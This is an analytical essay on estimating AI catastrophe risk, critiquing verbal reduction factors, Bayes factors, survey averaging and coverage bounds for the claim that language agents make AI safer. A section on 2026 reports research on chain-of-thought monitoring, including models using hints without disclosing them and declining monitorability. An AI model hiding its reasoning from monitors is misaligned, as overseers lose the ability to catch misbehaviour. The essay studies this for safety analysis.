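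Carlsmith's 2021 figures pass this test because the language agents in question date from 2023. But the figures were already out of date by then, because he had revised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022. The 2023 paper uses the old figures without mentioning the revision.

Faster AI progress cannot account for all of that increase. Even if the first two premises of his model are certain, the 2021 figures for the other four give only 9.88%. So he had either raised his probability for at least one of the later premises or added something for catastrophes outside the model. The baseline that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini needed, the risk given AGI, must have been higher than the risk by 2070, which includes the chance that AGI never arrives. If Carlsmith still gave his first premise 65%, that baseline was above 15%. The reduction factors would stay the same, but the remaining risk would be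 at least 50% higher.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a harder version of this difficulty, known as the problem of old evidence, in 1980. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein explained the excess with general relativity, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But someone who is already certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1 whether the theory is true or false, so the fact's Bayes factor is 1 and the odds on the theory don't change.

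One reply is to ask what the person's credence would have been without the fact. That is often hard to imagine, so a figure that somebody wrote down in 2021 helps here. Another reply, from Daniel Garber, is that physicists did learn something in 1915, namely that the theory accounts for the orbit. Readers of the 2023 paper may be in a similar position. They already knew that language agents existed, but the argument that such agents are easier to align was new to them. If so, they have to weigh the argument by asking how likely it is that someone could make such a good case if safe AGI were very hard to build.

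Evidence that people already expected to see is also weak evidence. In a May 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change over time, Carlsmith describes opening the Smallville paper and feeling, at a gut level, more inclined to think that he lives in a computer simulation. He then asked himself what probability he would have given, a year earlier, to one day seeing fairly smart artificial agents in a simulated human setting. His answer was "very high". A friend had predicted this months before and he had not doubted it, so he concluded that his gut reaction was mistaken.

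This follows from the rule that a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. So, as Carlsmith points out, someone who puts AI doom at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever putting it at 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%.

The same rule limits how far the appearance of language agents can lower a person's credence in the difficulty premise. Suppose the credence is 40% and would fall to 4% if language agents appeared. It could rise to at most 100% if they did not, so the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes can equal 40% only if the person thought the chance of their appearing was 62.5% or less. If the person thought the chance was 50%, the credence would have to rise to 76% if they did not appear. Someone who also started at 40% but was 90% sure that language agents would appear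 could not fall below 33% when they did.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the news is more than one experiment in a simulated town, because it includes the prospect that developers will build AGI itself this way. Few people would have called that 90% likely in 2021. They can also reply that the agents make the world safer instead of just informing people about it. But then forecasts from before 2023 should already have allowed for the chance of such an invention, and the limit applies to those forecasts too.

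### Robins's Bayes factors

In 2025, Robins used three "Bayes factors" that he later withdrew: 0.75 for the long record of failed predictions of doom, 0.2 for the superforecasters' low estimates, and 0.6 for the apparent calm of AI developers and government officials. Their product is 0.09, and he multiplied his estimate of 37.5% by it to get 3.38%.

Robins's first mistake was to multiply the probability by the Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds. A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%, which is about 1.5 times the figure he published.

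A more serious problem is that the three numbers were not really Bayes factors. To justify 0.2, Robins would have had to show that superforecasters are only a fifth as likely to give such low estimates if doom is coming as they are if it is not. If they tend to give low estimates for any unprecedented event, the true factor is close to 1. Robins now suspects they have such a bias. He argues that they are good at recurring short-term questions, but they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

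He drops the other two factors entirely, and his reasons also imply that they should have been close to 1. Nobody survives a human extinction to report it, so people would observe no past extinction however high the risk had been. Officials might have stayed silent because the danger was small, but also because they had missed it or were afraid to speak. Developers might race ahead because they think the benefits are worth the risk, or because they cannot stop alone.

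The factors probably overlapped as well. A superforecaster who gives doom a low probability has probably already considered the failed prophecies and the experts' calm. Multiplying all three factors breaks Turing's condition that the pieces of evidence be independent, and counts some of the reassurance twice. Robins also looked for corrections because the first answer seemed too high, so he had no safeguard against choosing factors that would bring it down to the number he wanted.

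In 2026 his calculation from the separate claims gave 42.22%, only slightly more than before, which the old factors would have reduced to 3.8%. He instead took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The result is 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%, so nearly all of the rise from 3.38% comes from the change of method.

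The new method still depends on the scale. Robins mentions that he could have made the adjustment logarithmically instead of linearly. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same 60% and 40% weights, gives 4.9%.

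## How multiplying premises magnifies the choice of factor

Applying the factors to odds instead of probabilities raised Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's results less than fourfold, but switching between their two mappings changes the result 37.5-fold, even though the mappings never differ by more than a factor of five on a single word. The total reduction is the product of the factors for the separate premises, so differences between the mappings multiply too.

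### How much each word contributes

The mappings differ by a factor of 5 on "very substantial" (10 versus 2) and by a factor of 1.5 on "moderate" (2 versus 4/3). "Very substantial" occurs twice and "moderate" once, so the combined results differ by a factor of 5 × 5 × 1.5 = 37.5.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which shows how much of the gap comes from each premise. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of each factor, so 1 means one order of magnitude.

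| Premise | First mapping | Second mapping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Power-seeking | 0.301 | 0.125 | 0.176 |
| Disempowerment | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Total | 2.301 | 0.727 | 1.574 |

The two "very substantial" grades account for 1.398 of the 1.574, or about 89%, so two readers who disagree about the result should focus on that phrase. If they agree on 10 for "very substantial" but not on a factor for "moderate", their answers will be 0.049% and 0.074%, whereas if they agree on 2 for "moderate" but not on a factor for "very substantial", their answers will be 0.049% and 1.24%.

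Writing *s* for the factor of "very substantial" and *m* for the factor of "moderate", the remaining risk is

9.88% / (*s*<sup>2</sup> × *m*).

| | *m* = 1.33 (25% cut) | *m* = 1.5 (33% cut) | *m* = 2 (50% cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2 (50% cut) | 1.85% | 1.65% | 1.24% |
| *s* = 3 (67% cut) | 0.82% | 0.73% | 0.55% |
| *s* = 5 (80% cut) | 0.30% | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| *s* = 10 (90% cut) | 0.074% | 0.066% | 0.049% |

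The second mapping is at the top left and the first at the bottom right. Values vary 25-fold within each column but only 1.5-fold within each row. Moving from *s* = 5 to *s* = 10 divides the risk by four, although a writer could easily describe an 80% cut and a 90% cut in the same words.

### Shared errors and independent errors

Suppose a writer uses a word to mean division by five, and a reader takes it to mean division by ten. The reader's divisor is twice what the writer meant. If the word applies to two premises, the combined divisor is too large by a factor of 4, and if it applies to six, by a factor of 64. In general, a misreading by a factor of *e* that repeats in *k* premises makes the combined divisor wrong by a factor of *e*<sup>*k*</sup>.

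The error grows more slowly if the reader goes too high on some premises and too low on others. Let the typical error be σ, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of each factor. The variances of independent errors add, so the total error over *k* premises has a standard deviation of σ√*k*. If the typical error in one premise is a factor of 2, the typical error over four premises is a factor of 2<sup>√4</sup> = 4, compared with 16 for a shared error. Over six premises it is about 5.5, compared with 64.

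Most real cases fall in between. If the errors in any two premises have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is σ√(*k*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)). With four premises and a correlation of one half, the typical error in the example is a factor of about 9.

A convention that gives each word one fixed factor repeats any error in that factor in every premise that uses the word. A reader who wrongly takes "very substantial" to mean a factor of 10 in the difficulty premise will do the same in the disempowerment premise. If the reader judged the two premises separately, some of the error could cancel. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind a factor of 5 for one premise and 20 for the other, reading both as 10 would give the right product by luck.

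Even independent errors compound if they tend in the same direction. A reader who overstates factors by 20% on average, with some scatter around that, will typically be about three times too high after six premises, because the scatter partly cancels but the average error compounds to 1.2<sup>6</sup>, or 2.99.

### Carlsmith's range for the baseline

The same compounding affects the baseline, and it explains why Carlsmith's 5% estimate could range from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high ones. Modest doubts about each premise, such as being unable to decide between 35% and 65%, are enough to produce this spread. If all six contributed equally, each high value would be just 1.85 times its low value, about the ratio of 65% to 35%, because 1.85<sup>6</sup> is about 40.

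Carlsmith also built a rough model that drew the probabilities at random from ranges. This narrowed the spread of results a bit, as expected from the square-root rule. If each of the six premises independently had an even chance of taking its low or high value, all six would be low only one time in 64. But he warns that this kind of sampling misses some correlations. Someone who overrates people's ability to control AI systems, for example, will probably give several premises too low a probability.

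Uncertainty about the baseline multiplies with uncertainty about how to interpret the words. The superforecasters' medians for the last four premises gave a baseline of 0.29%, which the first mapping lowers to 0.0015%. Carlsmith's own baseline with the second mapping gives 1.85%, nearly 1,300 times as much. The choice of baseline accounts for a factor of 34 and the choice of mapping for a factor of 37.5.

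### Cutting the argument into more or fewer premises

The result also depends on how many premises the argument has, which is partly a matter of presentation. For example, the shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix has only two steps once it is possible to build the systems. These are difficulty, at 35%, and everything after it, at 20%, which multiply to 7%.

Suppose somebody says that language agents reduce this risk "very substantially". A reader could apply that reduction once to the whole 7%, or to each of the two steps. The table compares both readings with the four-premise version and its original grades.

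| Where the words apply | First mapping: factor | Risk left | Second mapping: factor | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very substantial" once, to the whole | 10 | 0.7% | 2 | 3.5% |
| "Very substantial" to each of two premises | 100 | 0.07% | 4 | 1.75% |
| Original grades on four premises | 200 | 0.049% | 5.3 | 1.85% |

(The last row starts from 9.88% and the others from 7%, because the shorter version does not assume strong incentives to build the systems.)

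With the first mapping, the total reduction varies by a factor of 20 depending on how the argument is divided into premises, even though the verbal judgement sounds much the same. With the second, it varies by a factor of only 2.7. The division matters more when the factors are large, because each extra premise that receives the grade multiplies the total reduction by another large factor.

If a modeller splits a 40% premise into two steps, the chain rule requires the probabilities of the steps to multiply to 40%, so they might be 80% and 50%. No such rule applies to verbal claims of risk reduction. A person who thinks a development reduces the probability of a premise "very substantially" could easily say the same of both its parts, which would change the total reduction from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100.

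To keep the total at 10, two equal parts would need a factor of √10 each, or about 3.2, three would need about 2.2, and six would need only 1.47. A factor of 1.47 is a cut of 32%, not far above a "moderate" cut in the second mapping. Six fairly moderate reductions can therefore multiply to a single very substantial one, so no fixed factor for the phrase can be right both for a whole argument and for each of its steps.

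Merging premises can instead understate the reduction. Carlsmith's 20% step covers power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini graded the reduction in power-seeking "moderate" and in disempowerment "very substantial", which gives a combined factor of 20 in the first mapping. A single grade for the merged step can give at most 10, because "very substantial" is the strongest grade on their scale. This accounts for the difference between 100 and 200 in the table.

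Their headline figure of one order of magnitude is what the first mapping gives when "very substantial" applies once to the whole risk. A writer can keep the total and its parts consistent by choosing the total factor first, then dividing it among the premises.

Using fewer premises is not always safer. Carlsmith points out that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He thinks it might be valuable to expand his own argument into many more steps, though he also worries that extra premises can bias the estimates. A longer list is useful for thinking about a risk, as long as nobody attaches a standard factor to every line.

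### Averaging over the readings

A reader who can't tell which mapping a writer intended might weight the two equally and average the results, which gives 0.95%, close to the headline figure. This assumes that writers use each mapping as a whole, so that anyone who means 10 by "very substantial" also means 2 by "moderate", and other assumptions give other averages.

If each occurrence of a word could instead have either meaning independently, the reader can average the two values for each premise before multiplying. Difficulty becomes (0.04 + 0.20)/2 = 0.12, power-seeking becomes (0.325 + 0.4875)/2 = 0.406, and disempowerment also becomes 0.12. With 0.95 for catastrophe, the product is 0.56%.

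A more natural assumption is that "very substantial" means the same thing both times, while "moderate" varies independently. The average of 1/*s*<sup>2</sup> is then (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 and the average of 1/*m* is 0.625, so the risk is 9.88% × 0.13 × 0.625 = 0.80%.

| Assumption about the readings | Remaining risk | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with the two mappings as packages | 0.95% | 10.4 |
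| Average, with one meaning per word and the two words independent | 0.80% | 12.3 |
| Average, with every occurrence independent | 0.56% | 17.8 |
| Geometric mean of the two results | 0.30% | 32.7 |

The three averages differ because a shared reading makes extreme results more likely. If "very substantial" has the same meaning in both premises, the mild reading applies to both half the time, leaving a quarter of the risk. If its meaning varies independently between them, the mild reading applies to both only a quarter of the time.

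The geometric mean, the square root of 0.0494% × 1.8525%, is the midpoint of the range on a log scale. It is the same whether the readings are shared or independent, because correlation between the logarithms does not change the average of their sum. It therefore describes the middle of the range reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate of the risk.

Suppose a warehouse has 100,000 fuses, half from one maker, whose fuses fail 0.0494% of the time, and half from another, whose fuses fail 1.8525% of the time. About 25 of the better fuses and 926 of the worse ones will fail, for a total of 951. A fuse picked at random therefore has a 0.95% chance of failing. Someone who used the geometric mean of the two rates would expect only about 300 failures.

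The example also shows why the milder reading dominates. The worse fuses cause 97% of the failures, so making the better ones perfect would hardly change the total. Similarly, the first mapping can't lower the average much, however small its result is.

A reader therefore has to be very confident in the large factors to get a very low risk. With a weight of 90% on the first mapping, the average is 0.23%, still more than four times the result from that mapping alone. Lowering the average to 0.1% requires a weight of about 97%.

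The risk is proportional to one divided by the reduction factor, so the reader has to average the reciprocals of the factors. Averaging the factors themselves, 200 and 5.3, gives about 103, which would leave a risk of 0.096%, only a tenth of the correct average.

All of this applies to a reader who wants to adopt Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's judgement but does not know what they meant. The weights describe that uncertainty, and a reader with no basis for choosing them can report both results as a range.

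### The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

The main conclusion of Bates's essay on Carlsmith's model, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also depends on which kind of average is used. Bates argues that people overestimate the risk because they multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain those guesses are. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists the essay as a winner of a $25,000 third prize and adds that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

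Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI would be invented and added a claim to exclude deliberate misuse. The averages are geometric means of the odds, converted back into probabilities.

| Claim, given AGI and the claims above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
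|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
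| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer for the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts' product is 1.58 times as high as the whole group's, and their answer on the claim about humanity losing power is 1.33 times as high. That claim therefore accounts for about 62% of the gap on a log scale, although Bates says it appears to drive almost all of the difference. Most of the rest comes from the claim about deliberate misuse.

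To account for the uncertainty, Bates borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, the products had a geometric mean of about 1.6%, again calculated from the odds. About half were below 3%, but around one in twenty was 50% or more.

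Many of the products are low because a single low answer lowers the product and no later answer can raise it. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and answering 100% to the sixth question leaves that unchanged. As a check, Bates took Carlsmith's own six probabilities and varied each by no more than 1%. The simulation returned roughly Carlsmith's original answer, so the low results come from the wide spread of the survey answers.

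Several readers objected to the 1.6%, which is a geometric mean. Someone who thinks the probability of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 3% or 33% has an overall probability of 18%, the ordinary average. In the simulations, the ordinary average of the 5,000 products was about 9.6%. If one world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% to the total, already more than 1.6%.

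The objection is correct if we treat the simulated products as possible values of the risk, and the reasoning about alien civilisations is consistent with it. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would have ten billion other civilisations or none. The average number would be five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising, because it has a 50% chance. That 50% is also an average, because the probability of seeing none is 0 if the coin lands one way and 1 if it lands the other.

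Bates prefers the geometric mean of odds because an ordinary average treats 99% and 99.99% as almost the same opinion, although the second is far more confident. That is a fair reason to pool different people's answers to one question this way. But the geometric mean of odds also gives the lowest answers great influence. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean of the simulations from 1.6% to about 7%.

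Mixing the respondents' answers lowers the result too. Suppose one person gives 20% for all six claims and another gives 90%. Their own products are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If a computer picks one of their two answers at random for each claim, the average product is 0.55<sup>6</sup>, or 2.8%. In the actual survey, multiplying each person's own six answers gave an ordinary average of about 17%, compared with 9.6% after mixing. With the two mappings, treating every occurrence of a word as independent likewise lowers the average from 0.95% to 0.56%.

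Bates cares more about the spread than about any average, and the objections don't refute this part of the argument. Replying to one of them, Bates describes a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by a certain bad electrician have a 50% chance and all others about 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because it makes sense to sell or rewire the house if it was the bad electrician and to do almost nothing otherwise. Until the owner finds out, the fair price of fire insurance still depends on the 10%.

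## How the share of futures covered limits the total reduction

A safer technology lowers risk only in the futures where people use it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case therefore depends on how likely developers are to build AGI as a language agent and on how safe such agents are. The coverage share, *q*, is the probability that people will use the safer technology.

### The bound

Let *r* be the baseline risk, and suppose the technology divides it by *k* wherever people use it and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The total risk is then the average over the two kinds of future:

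total risk = *q* × *r*/*k* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Dividing *r* by this total gives the overall reduction factor:

1 / (*q*/*k* + 1 − *q*)

Making the technology safer raises *k* and shrinks the first term, but it doesn't change the remaining 1 − *q*. The overall factor therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − *q*), even if the technology is perfect. If 80% of the houses in a town have alarms that prevent every fire death, and the houses are otherwise alike, a fifth of the deaths will still occur, so the alarms in those houses can't reduce deaths by more than a factor of five. Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

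Reducing total risk tenfold requires covering at least 90% of futures, and reducing it 200-fold requires covering at least 99.5%. The table applies the two mappings only to covered futures and keeps the 9.88% baseline for the rest.

| Coverage share | Largest possible factor | Total risk, first mapping | Total risk, second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.96% | 5.87% |
| 80% | 5 | 2.02% | 3.46% |
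| 90% | 10 | 1.03% | 2.66% |
| 95% | 20 | 0.54% | 2.25% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.15% | 1.93% |
| 100% | no limit | 0.049% | 1.85% |

The choice of mapping matters much less when some futures aren't covered. At full coverage, the remaining risk is 37.5 times as high under the second mapping as under the first, but at 80% coverage it is only 1.7 times as high. Two people who disagree about whether "very substantial" means a tenfold or a twofold reduction may therefore disagree less about the total than they think, and may do better to argue about the coverage share.

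### Mixing futures before multiplying

At 80% coverage, the first mapping gives a total risk of 0.8 × 0.0494% + 0.2 × 9.88%, or about 2.0%. Averaging each premise over the two kinds of future before multiplying understates this total. The difficulty premise becomes 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.112, power-seeking becomes 0.39 and disempowerment becomes 0.112. With 0.95 for catastrophe, the product is about 0.46%.

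This is less than a quarter of the right answer. It implies a reduction factor of about 21, but a technology that covers 80% of futures can't reduce the total risk by more than a factor of five. Following 10,000 imaginary futures through the premises shows where the error occurs.

| Futures in which | Covered | Uncovered | Share uncovered | Probability given the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | |
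| The difficulty premise is also true | 320 | 800 | 71% | 0.112 |
| Power-seeking also occurs | 104 | 520 | 83% | 0.557 |
| Disempowerment also occurs | 4.2 | 208 | 98% | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe also occurs | 4.0 | 197.6 | 98% | 0.95 |

Language agents make the difficulty premise unlikely, so if it is true, the future probably doesn't have them. Conditioning on that premise raises the chance of a future without language agents from 20% to 71%, and the chance rises to 83% if power-seeking also occurs. Most of the remaining futures therefore get no benefit from readable plans, and the probability of the third premise falls only from 0.40 to 0.34. Averaging each premise separately gives 0.112 instead, because it applies the original 80% coverage to every premise and fails to condition on the earlier ones.

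The same thing happens whenever a technology lowers the probability of several premises at once. Averaging each probability separately would be right only if developers decided anew at each premise whether to use the technology.

Of the 10,000 futures, roughly 202 end in catastrophe, and about 198 of those are uncovered. Making language agents twice as safe would therefore prevent two of the catastrophes, while raising coverage from 80% to 90% would prevent nearly a hundred.

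### What a covered future has to be

The calculation sorts futures into covered and uncovered, but a single future could easily contain both language agents and more dangerous systems. Carlsmith's premises require only that *some* AGI systems seek power and succeed, so a future is fully covered only if every system capable of taking over is a language agent. Suppose ten developers build such systems, and each has an independent 95% chance of choosing the safer design. The chance that all ten choose it is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, about 60%, which limits the total reduction to a factor of 2.5. Developers copy one another, so the real chance would be higher than 60%, but still lower than the 95% for a single developer.

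A mixed world might also be safer than one with no language agents, since it would have fewer dangerous systems and people could use the agents to watch the ones that remained. If that halved the risk in uncovered futures, the limit at 80% coverage would double from five to ten. But the developers who reject a safer design may be the most careless. If the risk in uncovered futures were 15% instead of 9.88%, the limit would fall from five to 3.3.

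### Whether the grades already include deployment

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's grades already allow for the chance that people will not deploy language agents. On that reading, the 0.04 for the difficulty premise is an average over covered and uncovered futures. Adjusting it for the share of futures covered would count that chance twice.

They give four reasons to expect language agents to be widely deployed. First, language agents plan better than existing systems and pursue longer-term goals, which makes them more capable than their rivals. Their example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Second, people can instruct language agents in ordinary language, which makes them easier to use. Third, governments, companies and consumers all prefer systems whose behaviour they can understand. Fourth, the safety benefits will attract investment. They add that researchers can help bring this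 future about, so they recommend putting resources into language agents.

If the grades include deployment, the bound gives the minimum deployment that each set of numbers assumes. If uncovered futures keep the baseline risk, the second mapping's total factor of 5.3 requires a coverage share of at least 81%, and the headline reduction of one order of magnitude requires at least 90%. The first mapping requires at least 99.5%, even if language agents never cause a misalignment catastrophe. The four reasons make wide deployment plausible and perhaps support 81%, but none of them comes close to supporting 99.5%.

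The first mapping can't be meant to describe covered futures alone, because the paper says the grades already include the chance of deployment. If it did describe only those futures, the headline would be easier to explain, since a coverage share of 90.5% would bring the total reduction to a factor of exactly ten.

The *AI & Society* version of the paper adds an argument that language agents could become AGI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that many people see large language models as a promising path to AGI, and a language agent is such a model with added components. To become AGI, an agent would need ways to act effectively in the world, enough memory for long-term plans, and a model that reasons well enough to revise those plans. They see no obstacle in principle to any of this. But the argument shows only that AGI could be a language agent, and the share of futures covered depends on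 how likely that is.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that language agents may struggle with tasks that require practical know-how or experimentation. If reinforcement learning does better, developers will have an incentive to invest in that instead. Their answer is a hybrid, in which a language agent does the planning and calls on modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow tasks. In a comment on their post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one reader noted that a human planner can draw on everything stored in the brain, whereas a language agent has only the written version of its beliefs and goals. The reader wondered how much that would limit the agent's competitiveness, and whether it would have to wait for humans to invent new concepts as the world changed.

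The most direct objection came from the reader who had already questioned Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about models trained to act as agents. This reader accepted that language agents might be a safe approach but doubted that people would use only them, since models trained to act would probably be more useful or more profitable. Many developers would need persuading to give up the alternatives, the reader argued, so the other designs were relevant to any estimate of the total risk. In a later comment, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that they claim only a reduction in risk, not a guarantee of safety. That claim can be true if language agents cover any share of futures above zero, but the percentages they give require that share to be high.

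### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even complete deployment would not guarantee a 200-fold reduction, because the argument that language agents are safe could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for scientific estimates of very small risks. They point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated its probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

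P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

This is the coverage formula again, with sound arguments in place of covered futures. Neither term can be negative, so the total is at least the second term, P(X given not A) × P(not A). Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

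Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the rate of flaws. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

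Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: a mistake in the calculations, a model that leaves out something important, and an inadequate underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on an inadequate theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

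Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis estimated that a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, had a less than two in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous form of matter. The analysis takes about 30 steps. If each step had just a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which survivors would observe however dangerous the universe is. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

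*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later brought this point into legal scholarship. It discusses a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If there were a one in a billion chance that the physics is wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the probability of disaster would already be 10<sup>−18</sup>, and the original exponent would make no practical difference.

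One objection is that doubts about an argument could just as well lower the risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. They agree that the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It matters for language agents because the estimate would rise so much if the case for them failed. A flaw in a collider report leaves people with very little idea of the risk, whereas a flaw in the case for language agents returns them to the baseline of 9.88%. If that case has a 5% chance of failing completely, the risk is at least 5% of the baseline, or 0.49%, which is ten times the first mapping's result. Starting from the superforecasters' 0.29% would lower both figures, but the minimum would still be ten times the result.

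The second mapping is much less fragile, since the same 5% chance raises its result only from 1.85% to 2.25%.

The total reduction also depends on deployment and soundness together. If language agents have a 90% chance of wide deployment and, independently, a 90% chance of being as safe as claimed, both hold in 81% of futures, and the total reduction can be at most a factor of 5.3. A tenfold reduction would require each probability to be about 95%.

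Independent arguments can lower the floor. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider contains three. The first is that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second is that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays should already have produced dangerous ones. The third is that any able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The danger returns only if all three arguments fail. The case for language agents has some of this structure, because goals written in words and plans that people can read protect against different premises. If readable plans turned out to be useless but the first mapping's other two reductions held, the risk would be 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.49%, instead of the full baseline. But both protections depend on the language model doing what its text indicates,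 so they could easily fail together.

### Language agents in 2026

The forecast that people would build agents out of language models has held up well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy while other AI systems review their actions and written reasoning. Much of that reasoning is still in ordinary language. The model writes down intermediate thoughts and reads them back before continuing, as *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) explains. Agents that reason in words therefore cover a large share of futures, but the design that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defended covers a much smaller one, because developers now train the models themselves to act as agents.

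The written reasoning is informative but incomplete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had failed to reproduce the problem with GPT-4, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found it in newer models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such experiments, in which models often used a hint without mentioning it, and notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer in general-purpose models, compared with 74% to 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. Still, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching actions alone.

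OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), however, predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more intelligent, partly because better models can do more without writing anything down. The company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the evidence on behaviour is more encouraging than the evidence on detection. The decline is not inevitable, since Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, made models' reasoning more informative with an extra stage of training. For now, though, a tenfold cut in the disempowerment premise looks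 hard to defend. Halving it instead, while keeping the first mapping's other two reductions, raises the risk in covered futures from 0.05% to 0.25%.

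## Errors in estimating long chains of conditional probabilities

Both mappings start from Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises. Some critics argue that these are too low, because people who split an event into many stages and multiply the probabilities tend to underestimate how likely the event is. Psychologists have also found errors in the opposite direction, so it isn't obvious whether a given estimate is too high or too low.

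### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the forecast an instance of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number.

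Yudkowsky finds three errors in such arguments. One is failing to update on success in the earlier stages. A Trump who had won four stages would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Silver's numbers gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two stages, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

Suppose an unknown player enters a tennis tournament with six rounds. She is equally likely to be strong, winning 90% of her matches, or weak, winning 10%. Her chance of winning the tournament is about 27%, not the 1.6% we get by multiplying together six 50% chances, one for each match. The 50% applies only when we know nothing about her earlier results. After one win she is probably strong, so her chance in the next match is 82%, and after three wins it is 90%. Futures with and without language agents behave the same way, since the early premises mostly come true in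 the futures without them. Yudkowsky adds that people who know this still update too little, because imagining a surprise moves them less than seeing one.

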